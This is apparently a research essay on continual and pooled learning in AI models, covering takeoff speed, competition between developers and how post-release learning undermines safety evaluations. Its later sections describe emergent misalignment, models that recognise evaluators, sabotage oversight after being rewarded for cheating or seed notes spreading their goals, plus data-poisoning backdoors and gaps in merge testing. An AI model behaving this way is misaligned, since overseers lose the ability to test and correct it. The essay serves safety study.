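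Nadella went on to reject the premise of this remark, though people quote it as support for a runaway. He said that companies use several models, just as they use several kinds of database, and that no single model would have a data advantage in every field, region and type of customer at once. Microsoft makes money by running models from many companies, so he had a commercial reason to expect many winners. Still, the data terms in business contracts support his view, because they don't allow any developer today to learn from everybody.

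When Patel borrowed the phrase in December, he wrote that it would be "game set match" if fully solved continual learning appeared suddenly. Nadella's condition was that one model had all the data, however it got there. A company could meet either condition without the other. It might solve continual learning but have few customers, or have nearly all the customers with a mediocre learner.

Whether a lead grows comes down to a race between learning and copying. Let D be the leader's advantage in index points. Suppose the extra work that a better model attracts increases D by a fraction k each month, and rivals' copying reduces it by a fraction c. Then

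monthly change in D = (k − c) × D

The lead doubles in about ten months if k is 10% and c is 3%, and halves in about ten months if the values are swapped.

In December, Patel expected copying to outweigh the first laboratory's advantage. He thought that using the first version would reveal how it worked, so other laboratories would soon reproduce it and improve it slightly. He noted that earlier sources of advantage, such as data from chat users and synthetic training data, had done little to reduce competition. He suspected that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies had cancelled them out.

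The release history of reasoning models supports his claim about speed. In January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview. By the end of March, Google had the leading model.

Patel exaggerated when he wrote that the top three companies change places every month or less. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the index. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one, and each of Google's leads lasted less than four weeks. Rivals did keep up, but not equally well. In June 2026 Anthropic's best model was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's and about 8 points ahead of Google's, and 8 points is more than six months of progress at the current pace.

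This record is a better guide to c than to k, because there's no clear sign that any of these companies was pooling what its copies learned at work. Experience may also be harder to copy than a method. An engineer who tries out a rival's product may guess how it learns, but won't discover everything it has learned from a million sessions. Training on the rival's answers would recover some of those lessons, at least for the situations the engineer asked about.

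In August 2026, Patel predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model would get more use, harder work and more feedback. He also expected developers to release their best models sooner, since holding one back for four months would mean four months without learning from customers.

These predictions are in tension because the model that learns the most is the one in use, which may not be the best. Suppose a rival's model is 5 points worse but comes out four months earlier. To catch up by the time the leader releases its own, it must gain 1.25 points a month by learning from its users. That is 15 points a year, as much as current progress from all sources. The cautious leader keeps its lead if the rival learns more slowly than that, but if the rival learns faster, it overtakes the leader, and every company has a reason to release early.

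### How Patel's view has changed

The three essays agree more than their boldest sentences suggest, but they differ over competition.

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Broken, with plenty of warning | Partial, probably released in 2026 | Not discussed |
| Human-level learning | Even odds by 2032 | Another 5 to 10 years | No date |
| Pooling across copies | Might quickly amount to superintelligence | Powerful, with diminishing returns | Technically harder, but solvable in time |
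| Advantage to the leader | Not discussed | Rivals soon copy it | Grows faster, and customers find it hard to leave |

Patel's forecast for human-level learning hardly changed in 2025. In December he expected it in 5 to 10 years, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. He also still expected that, within a decade or two, there would be billions of human-like AIs that could merge what they learned.

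The change in August is about who benefits. Patel no longer mentioned diminishing returns or the earlier data advantages that had come to nothing, and he didn't explain why rivals would find this advantage harder to cancel out. Part of his answer may be lock-in, which could keep customers from leaving even if a rival copied the method perfectly. But lock-in protects a company's income without making its model smarter. It could even slow the leader down, because customers locked in to its competitors won't supply it with experience.

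### When each side would be right

The gain would arrive as a jump if the first widely used version already learned well and the developer had a large store of permitted records that earlier training hadn't used. The model's copies would also have to learn difficult skills, because local facts alone would raise usefulness more than capability. One company would widen its lead only if its extra users taught its model faster than rivals could catch up.

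The gain would be gradual if early versions were weak, if customers gave permission one at a time, or if most lessons were useful only where a copy had learned them. Early versions of new AI methods have usually been weak, and permission is limited today, so a gradual gain seems the better forecast for the first few years.

It is less certain after that. If good learning takes until 2032, far more copies will be at work than in 2027, so a method that finally worked would have much more experience to learn from at once. But each partial version released in the meantime would already have learned some of what that experience could teach. A late jump would therefore be largest if the early versions were good enough for companies to deploy widely but learned little from the work.

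## How would pooled learning change the speed of takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is a bigger change than a burst worth a few years of progress. Some expect AI to get there mainly by working. Companies would put copies into thousands of jobs, and the shared model would improve through what they learned. In this deployment view, pooled learning drives the whole process. Others expect AI to get there mainly by improving its own software inside data centres, and to learn most jobs afterwards. In this research view, pooled learning comes last and mostly affects how quickly an already powerful AI spreads through the economy.

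### Learning by doing the work

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* names continual learning as the main driver of progress once AI reaches human level, because people become more capable mostly through experience in their field. Reed (2026) makes the fullest argument for this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests but would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

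Reed starts from the uneven abilities of today's models. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law. He thinks this is because models become good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. Developers fill the gaps with purpose-built practice tasks. Mechanize, a company that makes these tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure.

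For most kinds of work, AI models have few examples to practise on. The internet has a vast number of actual computer programs, but mainly advice and commentary about raising money from investors or running for office. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that greater sample efficiency wouldn't help if there are no relevant examples. He admits he is partly guessing that AI companies lack the data they need.

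Simulated practice might fill the gap, but a developer who can't observe the real task can't easily tell whether the practice has helped. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. What customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so no simulator can look it up, however intelligent. This argument is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning.

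If Reed is right, the time that real-world events take limits the speed of takeoff, however many copies are at work. A lawsuit can take a year, and voters may judge a government only every four or five years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites self-driving cars as a precedent. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical considerations limit how fast each round of learning can go.

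Reed's argument is strongest for jobs that depend on how other people react. It is much weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a great many answers, and Reed himself makes an exception for code. People can also learn from very few lawsuits or product launches, so a machine that learned as well as they do would still need real experience, but perhaps not much.

### Research first, jobs later

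Forethought expects developers to build such a machine before AI learns most jobs. It divides the future into three phases:

1. **Scaling.** Developers continue with roughly today's methods until AI matches people at AI research.
2. **Software intelligence explosion.** AI systems rapidly improve AI software in a data centre, while their abilities at unrelated work may rise much more slowly.
3. **Broad deployment.** AI becomes expert in thousands of particular jobs by learning from data about them.

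The research and deployment phases would overlap. Forethought expects them to overlap much more without a software intelligence explosion, which would look a lot like what Patel describes.

Forethought says the explosion starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Using both might be like having ten times as much research labour. If labour accounts for half of progress and computation for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Forethought estimates that AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast.

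The benefit would be a more efficient way of learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making the models bigger wouldn't close the gap. The usual formula for a model's error has one term that depends on size and another that depends on data, and increasing size reduces only the first. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for the same error only about tenfold.

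Forethought thinks a learning method developed on simulated tasks would also work in a real workplace, such as an insurance office, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is hopeless at Go. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory. Developers could also test for transfer as they went, for example by developing a method on programming and mathematics, trying it on specialised accounting software, and keeping the versions that worked on both.

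This is a good reply to Reed's doubt that researchers could perfect a learning algorithm without real jobs to test it on, but it does less to answer his point about markets. AlphaZero could play unlimited games with fixed rules and a clear result each time, and office work offers none of these. Forethought accepts that AI would still need records of real work, and it assumes firms will supply them when it guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. In jobs where results take years, even an excellent learner would depend at first on what experienced people could show it.

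Patel's more basic objection is that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn are very unlikely to discover how to give machines that ability. Kokotajlo replied that they only have to speed up the usual process of research. In a comment on the December essay, he wrote that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, then a few years from now automation might compress the remaining 5 to 15 years into one to three, a fivefold acceleration. Forethought's twofold speed-up would shorten them only to two and a half to seven and a half, so Kokotajlo's dates require research to accelerate well beyond the point where AI first matches human researchers. He expects this to happen, with one boost when AI takes over programming and another when it takes over the rest of the research.

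A reader of the Forethought article raised the difficulty that good researchers need taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and that keeping taste current in a fast-moving field may itself require efficient learning. Forethought describes a related problem as a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned current methods from millions of blog posts and billions of lines of code. When an AI invents a method, no such material exists for it, and the AI may be worse at using the new method than the one it replaced. Data also become harder to improve once models outperform the people whose work they used to copy.

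Forethought expects these problems to lengthen every step without stopping the acceleration. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks instead. Forethought would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long. These estimates assume that each new method is about as hard for AI to master as the last. If each new method were harder than the last, the later steps might not get shorter.

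### How much learning could one training run buy?

In his reply to Patel's first essay, Greenblatt compares a training run with a human lifetime, which shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on the computation needed for each lesson. His figure for a lifetime corresponds to a brain that performs 300 trillion operations a second for about 32 years, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would equal about 3,300 lifetimes, or more than 100,000 years of learning. If a machine learned as well as a talented person from the same amount of computation, its developer could make it vastly superhuman without extra chips or a self-reinforcing loop.

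Pooled learning would also take little compute. At that rate, 10,000 copies learning around the clock for a year would use about 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the training run's total.

Greenblatt infers that machines will learn less efficiently than people, or use more computation on each lesson. The arithmetic shows only that change would otherwise be extremely abrupt, so the inference also depends on the judgement that nothing so abrupt is about to happen.

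Patel's figures for data give the inference some independent support. If a child's brain processes 200 million tokens in 18 years, it performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per token. A training run of 10²⁷ operations on 10 to 100 trillion tokens performs only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per token. The comparison is loose because brains do much more than process language, but it fits the idea that learning from few examples requires more computation per example.

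If a machine needed no more experience than a person but 1,000 times as much computation per lesson, the training run would contain about three lifetimes of experience instead of 3,300, and a year of learning by 10,000 copies would take as much computation as 95 such runs. The developer would have to let most copies work without learning, and adding more copies would barely speed anything up until computation became cheaper. Patel's "dreaming", in which a model rehearses imagined situations, would have this problem.

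Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. It would make up for slow learning with more data, more practice tasks and a lot of computation. His order of events is therefore closer to Forethought's than to Patel's, although he shared Patel's rough estimate that things would "go crazy" around 2032.

### When would the loop feed itself?

Pooled learning could accelerate without any AI researchers. A better model would attract more work, the extra copies would gather experience faster, and the model would improve faster still. Let C be capability and N the number of copies:

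N = C^q

growth of C per year = k × N^p = k × C^(pq)

The exponent q measures how strongly use responds to capability. With q = 2, a model that is twice as capable gets four times as many copies. The exponent p measures how much extra copies speed up learning. With p = 0.5, four times as many copies learn twice as fast. The shape of the curve depends only on the product pq. In the table, capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.5 a year.

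| pq | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 16 | 256 |

When pq is below 1, growth is polynomial, and each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, it is explosive, because each doubling takes less time than the last. In the bottom row, the formula reaches infinity after eight years, but the company would run out of chips, customers or things to learn long before then. The rows are almost the same after one year, so early growth would be poor evidence of later growth.

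In the SOP experiment, four robots learned roughly four times as fast as one, which suggests a p of about 1. In much larger fleets, p should fall towards zero once copies mostly repeat each other or wait for the next round of feedback. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something similar in AI research, with more agents bringing more loss and repetition, and progress that looks closer to linear than exponential. By contrast, a reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thinks research has such a long tail of rare problems that even the billionth copy would see something important that the others had missed.

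The simple model also leaves out the fact that later lessons are harder to come by. We can add this with the power law for returns per copy, in which error falls as total experience, E, to the power −β. If we measure capability as 1 divided by the error, then C grows as E^β, and the copies gather new experience at a rate proportional to

C^q = E^(βq)

This is the same equation with β in place of p, so growth is explosive only if βq is above 1. With β = 0.5, halving the errors would have to more than quadruple the number of copies. With β = 0.37, the figure for language-model training data, halving the errors would have to multiply the number of copies by more than 6.5, and with β = 0.1 by more than 1,000. An explosion through deployment alone therefore needs either unusually rich experience or a very strong response from customers to fewer errors.

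There is less evidence about q because no developer publishes both the number of copies it runs and a consistent measure of their skill. q probably isn't constant. The same reader argues that automating all of a complicated job is worth far more than automating 90% to 99% of it. Demand might grow slowly for years, surge when copies no longer need a supervisor, and flatten once they have taken over most available work. The loop could then be explosive for a while, even if it wasn't before or afterwards.

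The research route has a similar loop, but a developer can decide how many copies to assign to research. If labour accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, then p = 0.5 and q would have to be above 2. Experiments also need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this need as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. The September article adds that some software improvements work better in larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, this effect could halve the estimated strength of the loop and "very plausibly" prevent an explosion.

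Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also find that acceleration depends on the product of such exponents around each loop. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are now too weak to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. One sign of this is that the length of task the best models can do, measured in human working time, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling about every four and a half months (Import AI, *Automating AI Research*, 2026). Many tasks in AI research take a person only a few hours. But Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow gains, on tests of AI research, from broad gains in other valuable work, and Reed's whole case is that the narrow gains won't carry over.

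The routes may also combine, because AI research is itself a job that copies can do and learn from. A developer doesn't need a customer's permission to learn from those copies, and many experiments give results within hours or days. Pooled learning could therefore work well inside AI companies years before a law firm agrees to take part. It would then speed up the research route first, and takeoff might begin out of public view instead of in the offices and hospitals where people had expected to see it.

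### Warning time, visibility and power

If AI learned mainly through deployment, workers such as accountants and translators would notice the copies beside them getting better, and governments would have time to react between stages. With automated AI research, the biggest gains could come before the public saw any new product. Transformer describes people who expect the research route as predicting that AI will become capable of transforming the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. Their opponents think the breakthroughs might take five years, 20 years or longer. Both camps accept that some results can't be hurried. For example, finding out which medicines slow ageing may take 60 years.

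Visible change can still be too fast to manage. If AI learned most jobs within a year, as in Forethought's scenario, the economic change would be obvious, but a parliament might pass only one or two relevant laws in that time. The warning could be shortest if the two routes happened in sequence. Suppose companies had already put millions of copies to work that learned little from their experience, and an automated laboratory then discovered a much better way to learn. Because the slow spread that Reed relies on would already have happened, the developer could supply the new method to all of those copies at the next update.

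People who expect the fastest takeoff also tend to worry about it most, and some would welcome a delay. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo said that lengthening his forecast by a few years felt like getting a better prognosis from his doctor. He has since shortened it by 11 months.

Deployment would spread power more widely at first. Hospitals, manufacturers and governments hold the experience that AI would need, and Reed thinks they have far more bargaining power than they realise. He says Ukraine is already using this power, and suggests that Europe's long record in science and industry could be worth a great deal. But he also thinks AI companies may decide to get the experience by running businesses themselves, taking over one industry after another. Together with the lock-in that Patel predicts, that could leave a few companies in control of much of the economy, even though the process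 would be visible to everyone.

On the research route, power would go to whoever had the best models and enough chips to run them. Short leads would also matter more. If research ran at five times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace, and rivals couldn't study a model the leading company had never released. That company would still need to learn how hospitals and factories work, so their owners would have useful records to sell. But a machine that learned as quickly as a person would need records from only a few hospitals and factories, and each owner would know that another might sell first.

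## What would it mean for safety assessments?

Developers and governments want to know how dangerous a new model is before the public can use it. Evaluators may ask it to help with a cyberattack, check that it refuses, or look for signs that it deceives its users. Their findings apply to the model customers later use only because the developer has frozen its weights. If the model keeps learning after release, customers will be using a version that the evaluators did not test.

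### Twenty-one versions later

Suppose that once a day a developer merges what its copies have learned, and that a full evaluation takes three weeks. By the time the evaluators report, 21 newer versions exist. With the five-hour cycle that Cursor uses for Composer, there would be about 100.

The developer could instead delay merges until testing is complete and release a new version every three weeks. A lesson learned just after one version went to the evaluators would wait three weeks for the next version and another three for the results. On average, lessons would take about four and a half weeks to reach other users. At 15 index points a year, those users would be about 1.3 points further behind than with daily merging.

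Merging less often would cause little delay if the model learns from stored records. The delay would be much longer for skills that take repeated rounds of trial and correction on real work. A skill that needs 100 rounds, with a merge after each, would take a little over three months to learn if merges are daily, and almost six years if they happen every three weeks.

Alternatively, several teams could work in parallel, each on a different day's version. Every version would get a full test and users would always have a version that is three weeks old, but the developer would have to pay for 21 evaluations at once.

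*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this problem "loss of certification" and argues that it is a bigger burden than the computing time that learning requires, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the file that the developer released. This might satisfy a rule that identifies a model by its file. But a model that has learned something behaves differently, so the old test results could still be out of date.

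### What could change between tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. It learns how to exploit software weaknesses from security researchers who discuss them with it for good reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them are honest professionals, so if user satisfaction drives the updates, CodeBot learns to comply more often, even with people who are lying. It might also learn to recognise evaluators' formal questions and answer them more cautiously than customers' questions.

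Ordinary learning can weaken a model's refusals because the same weights hold both its skills and its safety training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a subtler way refusals can fail. Developers train a model to avoid what it understands as harmful at the time. If experience later changes which actions it classes as harmful or deceptive, the same training may lead to different answers.

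Some jobs also reward bad habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, compares a copy learning at work to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also points out that developers would lose the precaution of removing dangerous material from the training data, because a copy could come across the same material at work and learn it.

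Changes like these affect only one customer if they happen in a private fork, but in a pooled model they reach everybody at the next merge. Composer's tricks for avoiding bad scores could spread this way. Shared notes can spread faults too, and the June essay relays an argument that some faults would spread especially easily. A copy that wanted future copies to share its goals would have a reason to write notes that brought this about, while a copy without that wish would have no reason to counteract them. This is speculative, but people have already seen chatbots encourage users to pass on text that recreates a particular chatbot personality elsewhere.

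### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A changing model is harder to test when a lesson from one job affects its behavior in others. This happens in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave violent or power-hungry answers to ordinary questions. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). Most of the effect disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

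*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to filter out. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. In pooled learning, customers' approval could act as the reward, and customers sometimes approve of bad work.

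In a test closer to everyday use, the OpenAI team rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks. The model then deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, though it did not become broadly malicious.

Studies differ on how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two became consistently worse, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models with four to 70 billion weights on 13 datasets chosen because they cause the problem. Most of the models got noticeably worse, with no clear relation to size. The choice of training data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since insecure code did less damage than most of the other datasets.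 Two smaller studies also found substantial effects from training on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on unrelated subjects, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17–35%.

Good training data rarely caused the problem in the two studies that measured it. Most copies would presumably learn from competent work, so the danger comes mainly from jobs where customers or scoring rules reward something bad.

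Domingues and colleagues also show that a test can easily miss the damage. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately on 3,202 test items, excluding items on the training subject. A score of 0 means the model got no worse, and 1 means it got as bad as possible. Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. If it had deceived in 60% of cases before training, for example, it would deceive in 77% afterwards. Among pairs of trained models with identical results on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

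Factors other than changed intentions also affect these scores. The worst model, Ministral-3-14B, scored 0.565, but it had lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, which may explain some of its bad answers. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, perhaps because the training method reached only part of that model's unusual design.

Stopping training early works well to prevent the effect in a single round of training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they began to misbehave. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task and showed no significant misbehaviour on other subjects. But a model that learns from every day's work has no obvious point at which to stop.

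Wang and colleagues suppressed the misbehaviour completely with about 200 good examples. Training on so few examples would be practical before every merge, but the effect may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and more risky advice could misalign the model again.

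### Traits that pass between related models

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), for example, researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. That copy wrote numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

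By the tenth generation, the model showed no preference for owls if the researchers left out the standard instruction that precedes a conversation. But when they applied that model's internal changes to the original model, the preference came back, even without the instruction. A test of behaviour could therefore have missed a trait that was still present.

In earlier experiments, traits passed only between models that had the same base or behaved alike. Copies of one model meet this condition because they have the same base. If a developer distilled 10,000 specialists back into the model they had all started from, unwanted traits might transfer along with their skills, even if the developer had filtered the records for anything suspicious. Related traits may change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences and found that teaching a student model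 to prefer one colour also affected its preference for similar colours.

The risk of subliminal learning may depend on how the developer trains the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect appeared when training small adapters (LoRA is the common kind) but vanished when updating all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on whether the model saw the same instructions in training and testing. If this holds more widely, central training that updates every weight would be fairly safe from subliminal learning, while the adapters that make private versions affordable would be more exposed.

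### Poisoned records

Somebody might also corrupt the pool deliberately. In data poisoning, an attacker gets harmful examples into a model's training data. Some of these create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and seem normal otherwise.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write nonsense. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much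 clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

When the team fine-tuned finished models to add a backdoor that switched off refusals, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, but only slowly.

So a larger pool gives less protection than one might expect, and it also contains more attackers. If one user in 100,000 is hostile, a pool of 10,000 users probably has none, while a pool of ten million has about 100. The experimental results may not carry over to the leading models, however, because those models are far larger than the ones tested and the researchers put their documents straight into the training data. A developer could filter and score users' records first and limit how much any one account contributes, as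 Google does when it trains on data from phones, but these steps would also hold back rare but useful lessons.

### Could developers test every merge?

Cursor already tests every new version of Composer. For systems that change often, *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, which reveals what has changed, and on a fresh set, which shows how the system copes with unfamiliar ones. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

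D = share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of response

The types might be answering, refusing, asking a person or taking an action. If the new version chooses a different type for 30 of 10,000 requests, D is 0.3%, and someone can review those 30. The measure misses changes within a type, such as a correct answer becoming a wrong one, so it needs to be used with an accuracy test.

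A quick test will also miss rare faults. To be 95% sure that a fault affects fewer than one request in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 results with no failures. If a million copies each handled 100 requests a day, a fault that affected one request in 10,000 would occur 10,000 times a day. More testing doesn't help much against a backdoor, because the evaluators don't know the trigger.

Testing a merge repeatedly also makes a faulty one more likely to pass. If a test catches a certain fault 95% of the time, and the developer keeps adjusting the merge without fixing that fault, the merge has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that developers not judge a new version only by the scores they used to select it, and that they also test it with the memory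 and tools it will have in use. Testing with memory is difficult for a copy with months of saved experience, because an evaluator would have to invent a realistic history for it.

A good result is also weak evidence that a model will stay safe after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 that became much less safe after a single update on harmless data, and stayed that way through hundreds more. Testers who see only a model's answers therefore can't rule out such a failure. The researchers call this model fragile, so ordinary models may not fail as easily.

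### Limits on change

A developer could set a limit on drift in behaviour and require a full evaluation whenever a new version exceeds it. The developer should compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, as well as with yesterday's, because daily changes too small to cause alarm can add up. If each daily merge changes the type of response for 0.3% of requests, the total after 90 merges could be as high as 27%. Limiting how far the weights may move would be less useful, because a small movement can have a large effect on behaviour.

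Choosing what the model learns from might reduce drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that examples with large gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the weights, do the most damage to safety training. Leaving them out preserved more of that training while the models still learned their tasks well. But this filtering could also remove some of the surprising examples that a model would learn the most from, and finding such examples is a large part of the reason for pooling.

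Looking inside the model could reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern they call a "toxic persona". It was active in all their misaligned models and sometimes appeared before their tests detected any misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a related group of patterns throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. A developer could check a few dozen such patterns at every merge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative supports this idea but warns that today's methods describe a fixed model. After many updates, the pattern that once controlled refusals may no longer do so.

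Developers could also use measured capability to decide when to run the full tests. For example, they could run a short test of hacking skill after every merge and bring in experts if the score rose sharply. This would catch gains in the skills that the short test covered, but would miss a model that had become less honest without becoming more capable. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's general ability fell by 1.7 points on average while its misbehaviour rose by almost a third of the possible amount.

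### Release to a few, and keep the old version

A developer can give a new version to 1% of its copies first. If it has a million copies that each handle 100 requests a day, that 1% would still handle a million real requests in a day, so a fault that affected one request in 100,000 would occur about ten times. Someone would have to notice it, though, and mistakes in work such as tax advice can stay hidden for a year. The 1% might also not do any of the jobs in which the fault appears.

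When the developer finds a fault, it can roll the model back to an earlier version, and can do so quickly if it has kept the old weights. This is an advantage over a human workforce that has picked up a bad habit. But if the fault entered the model 60 days ago, rolling back that far also discards 60 days of useful lessons. The model could relearn them from the developer's records, provided the developer still has those records and can identify the bad ones. A rollback also cannot undo what the copies have already done, or remove the fault from private forks and other models that learned from the faulty version.

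Written notes are easier to delete, but the developer still has to find any other notes that copies wrote after reading the bad one.

### What private forks add

If 5,000 companies each have a fork that changes every day, testing each fork once a month means 60,000 evaluations a year. A team that takes three weeks over an evaluation can complete about 17 a year, so the work would require roughly 3,500 teams. Developers would have to automate most of the testing, or fully test only a sample of forks and those used in risky fields.

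Confidentiality makes testing harder, since a law firm may not be able to let outsiders question its fork freely. A proper test also takes a lot of work, as *Thomson* (2026) shows in its description of how one team evaluates a continually trained model. The evaluators need to measure both how good the model is and what has changed since the starting version. Because they can't know in advance where the model will have got worse, they cover six broad areas, and they have practising lawyers judge the answers. Few customers could afford to do this for every fork.

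Merging forks that are each safe may also produce an unsafe model. One fork might be able to identify dangerous substances and another to order laboratory work, but only the merged model could combine these abilities. The developer would therefore have to test the merged model even if every fork had passed.

In a column in Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal proposes using liability law to deal with forks. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning. Their responsibility would end there, as an electricity supplier's ends at the customer's meter. A company that trained its own fork would then be strictly liable for any harm the fork caused, however careful the company had been. This would give companies a strong reason to test their forks. But the proposal fits pooled learning badly, because what a fork learns goes back into the shared model. If a hospital's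 fork passes something dangerous to the shared model and an insurer's copy then does harm, the hospital and the developer have both contributed, and the insurer may have had no way to know about the danger.

### What the rules already require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that learn after release. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must manage risks throughout the system's life, as *General Machine Learning* (2026) notes. They must also reassess whether a system complies with the Act after a substantial modification. Changes that a system learns don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the original assessment. These duties don't apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

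The exemption suits a narrow system that adjusts itself in predictable ways. But nobody could describe in advance what a million copies in a thousand jobs would learn. If they learned something unplanned that put the system's compliance in doubt, the provider would need a new assessment. With daily merges, this might happen often.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the European Commission's July 2025 code of practice gives developers of the most powerful ones a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must update their risk report when a change seriously undermines their case that the model is safe enough. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the assessment before releasing the change. They must also generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, even if nothing major has happened.

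These duties mostly don't apply to private forks. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. A law firm's fork would hardly ever use close to that much.

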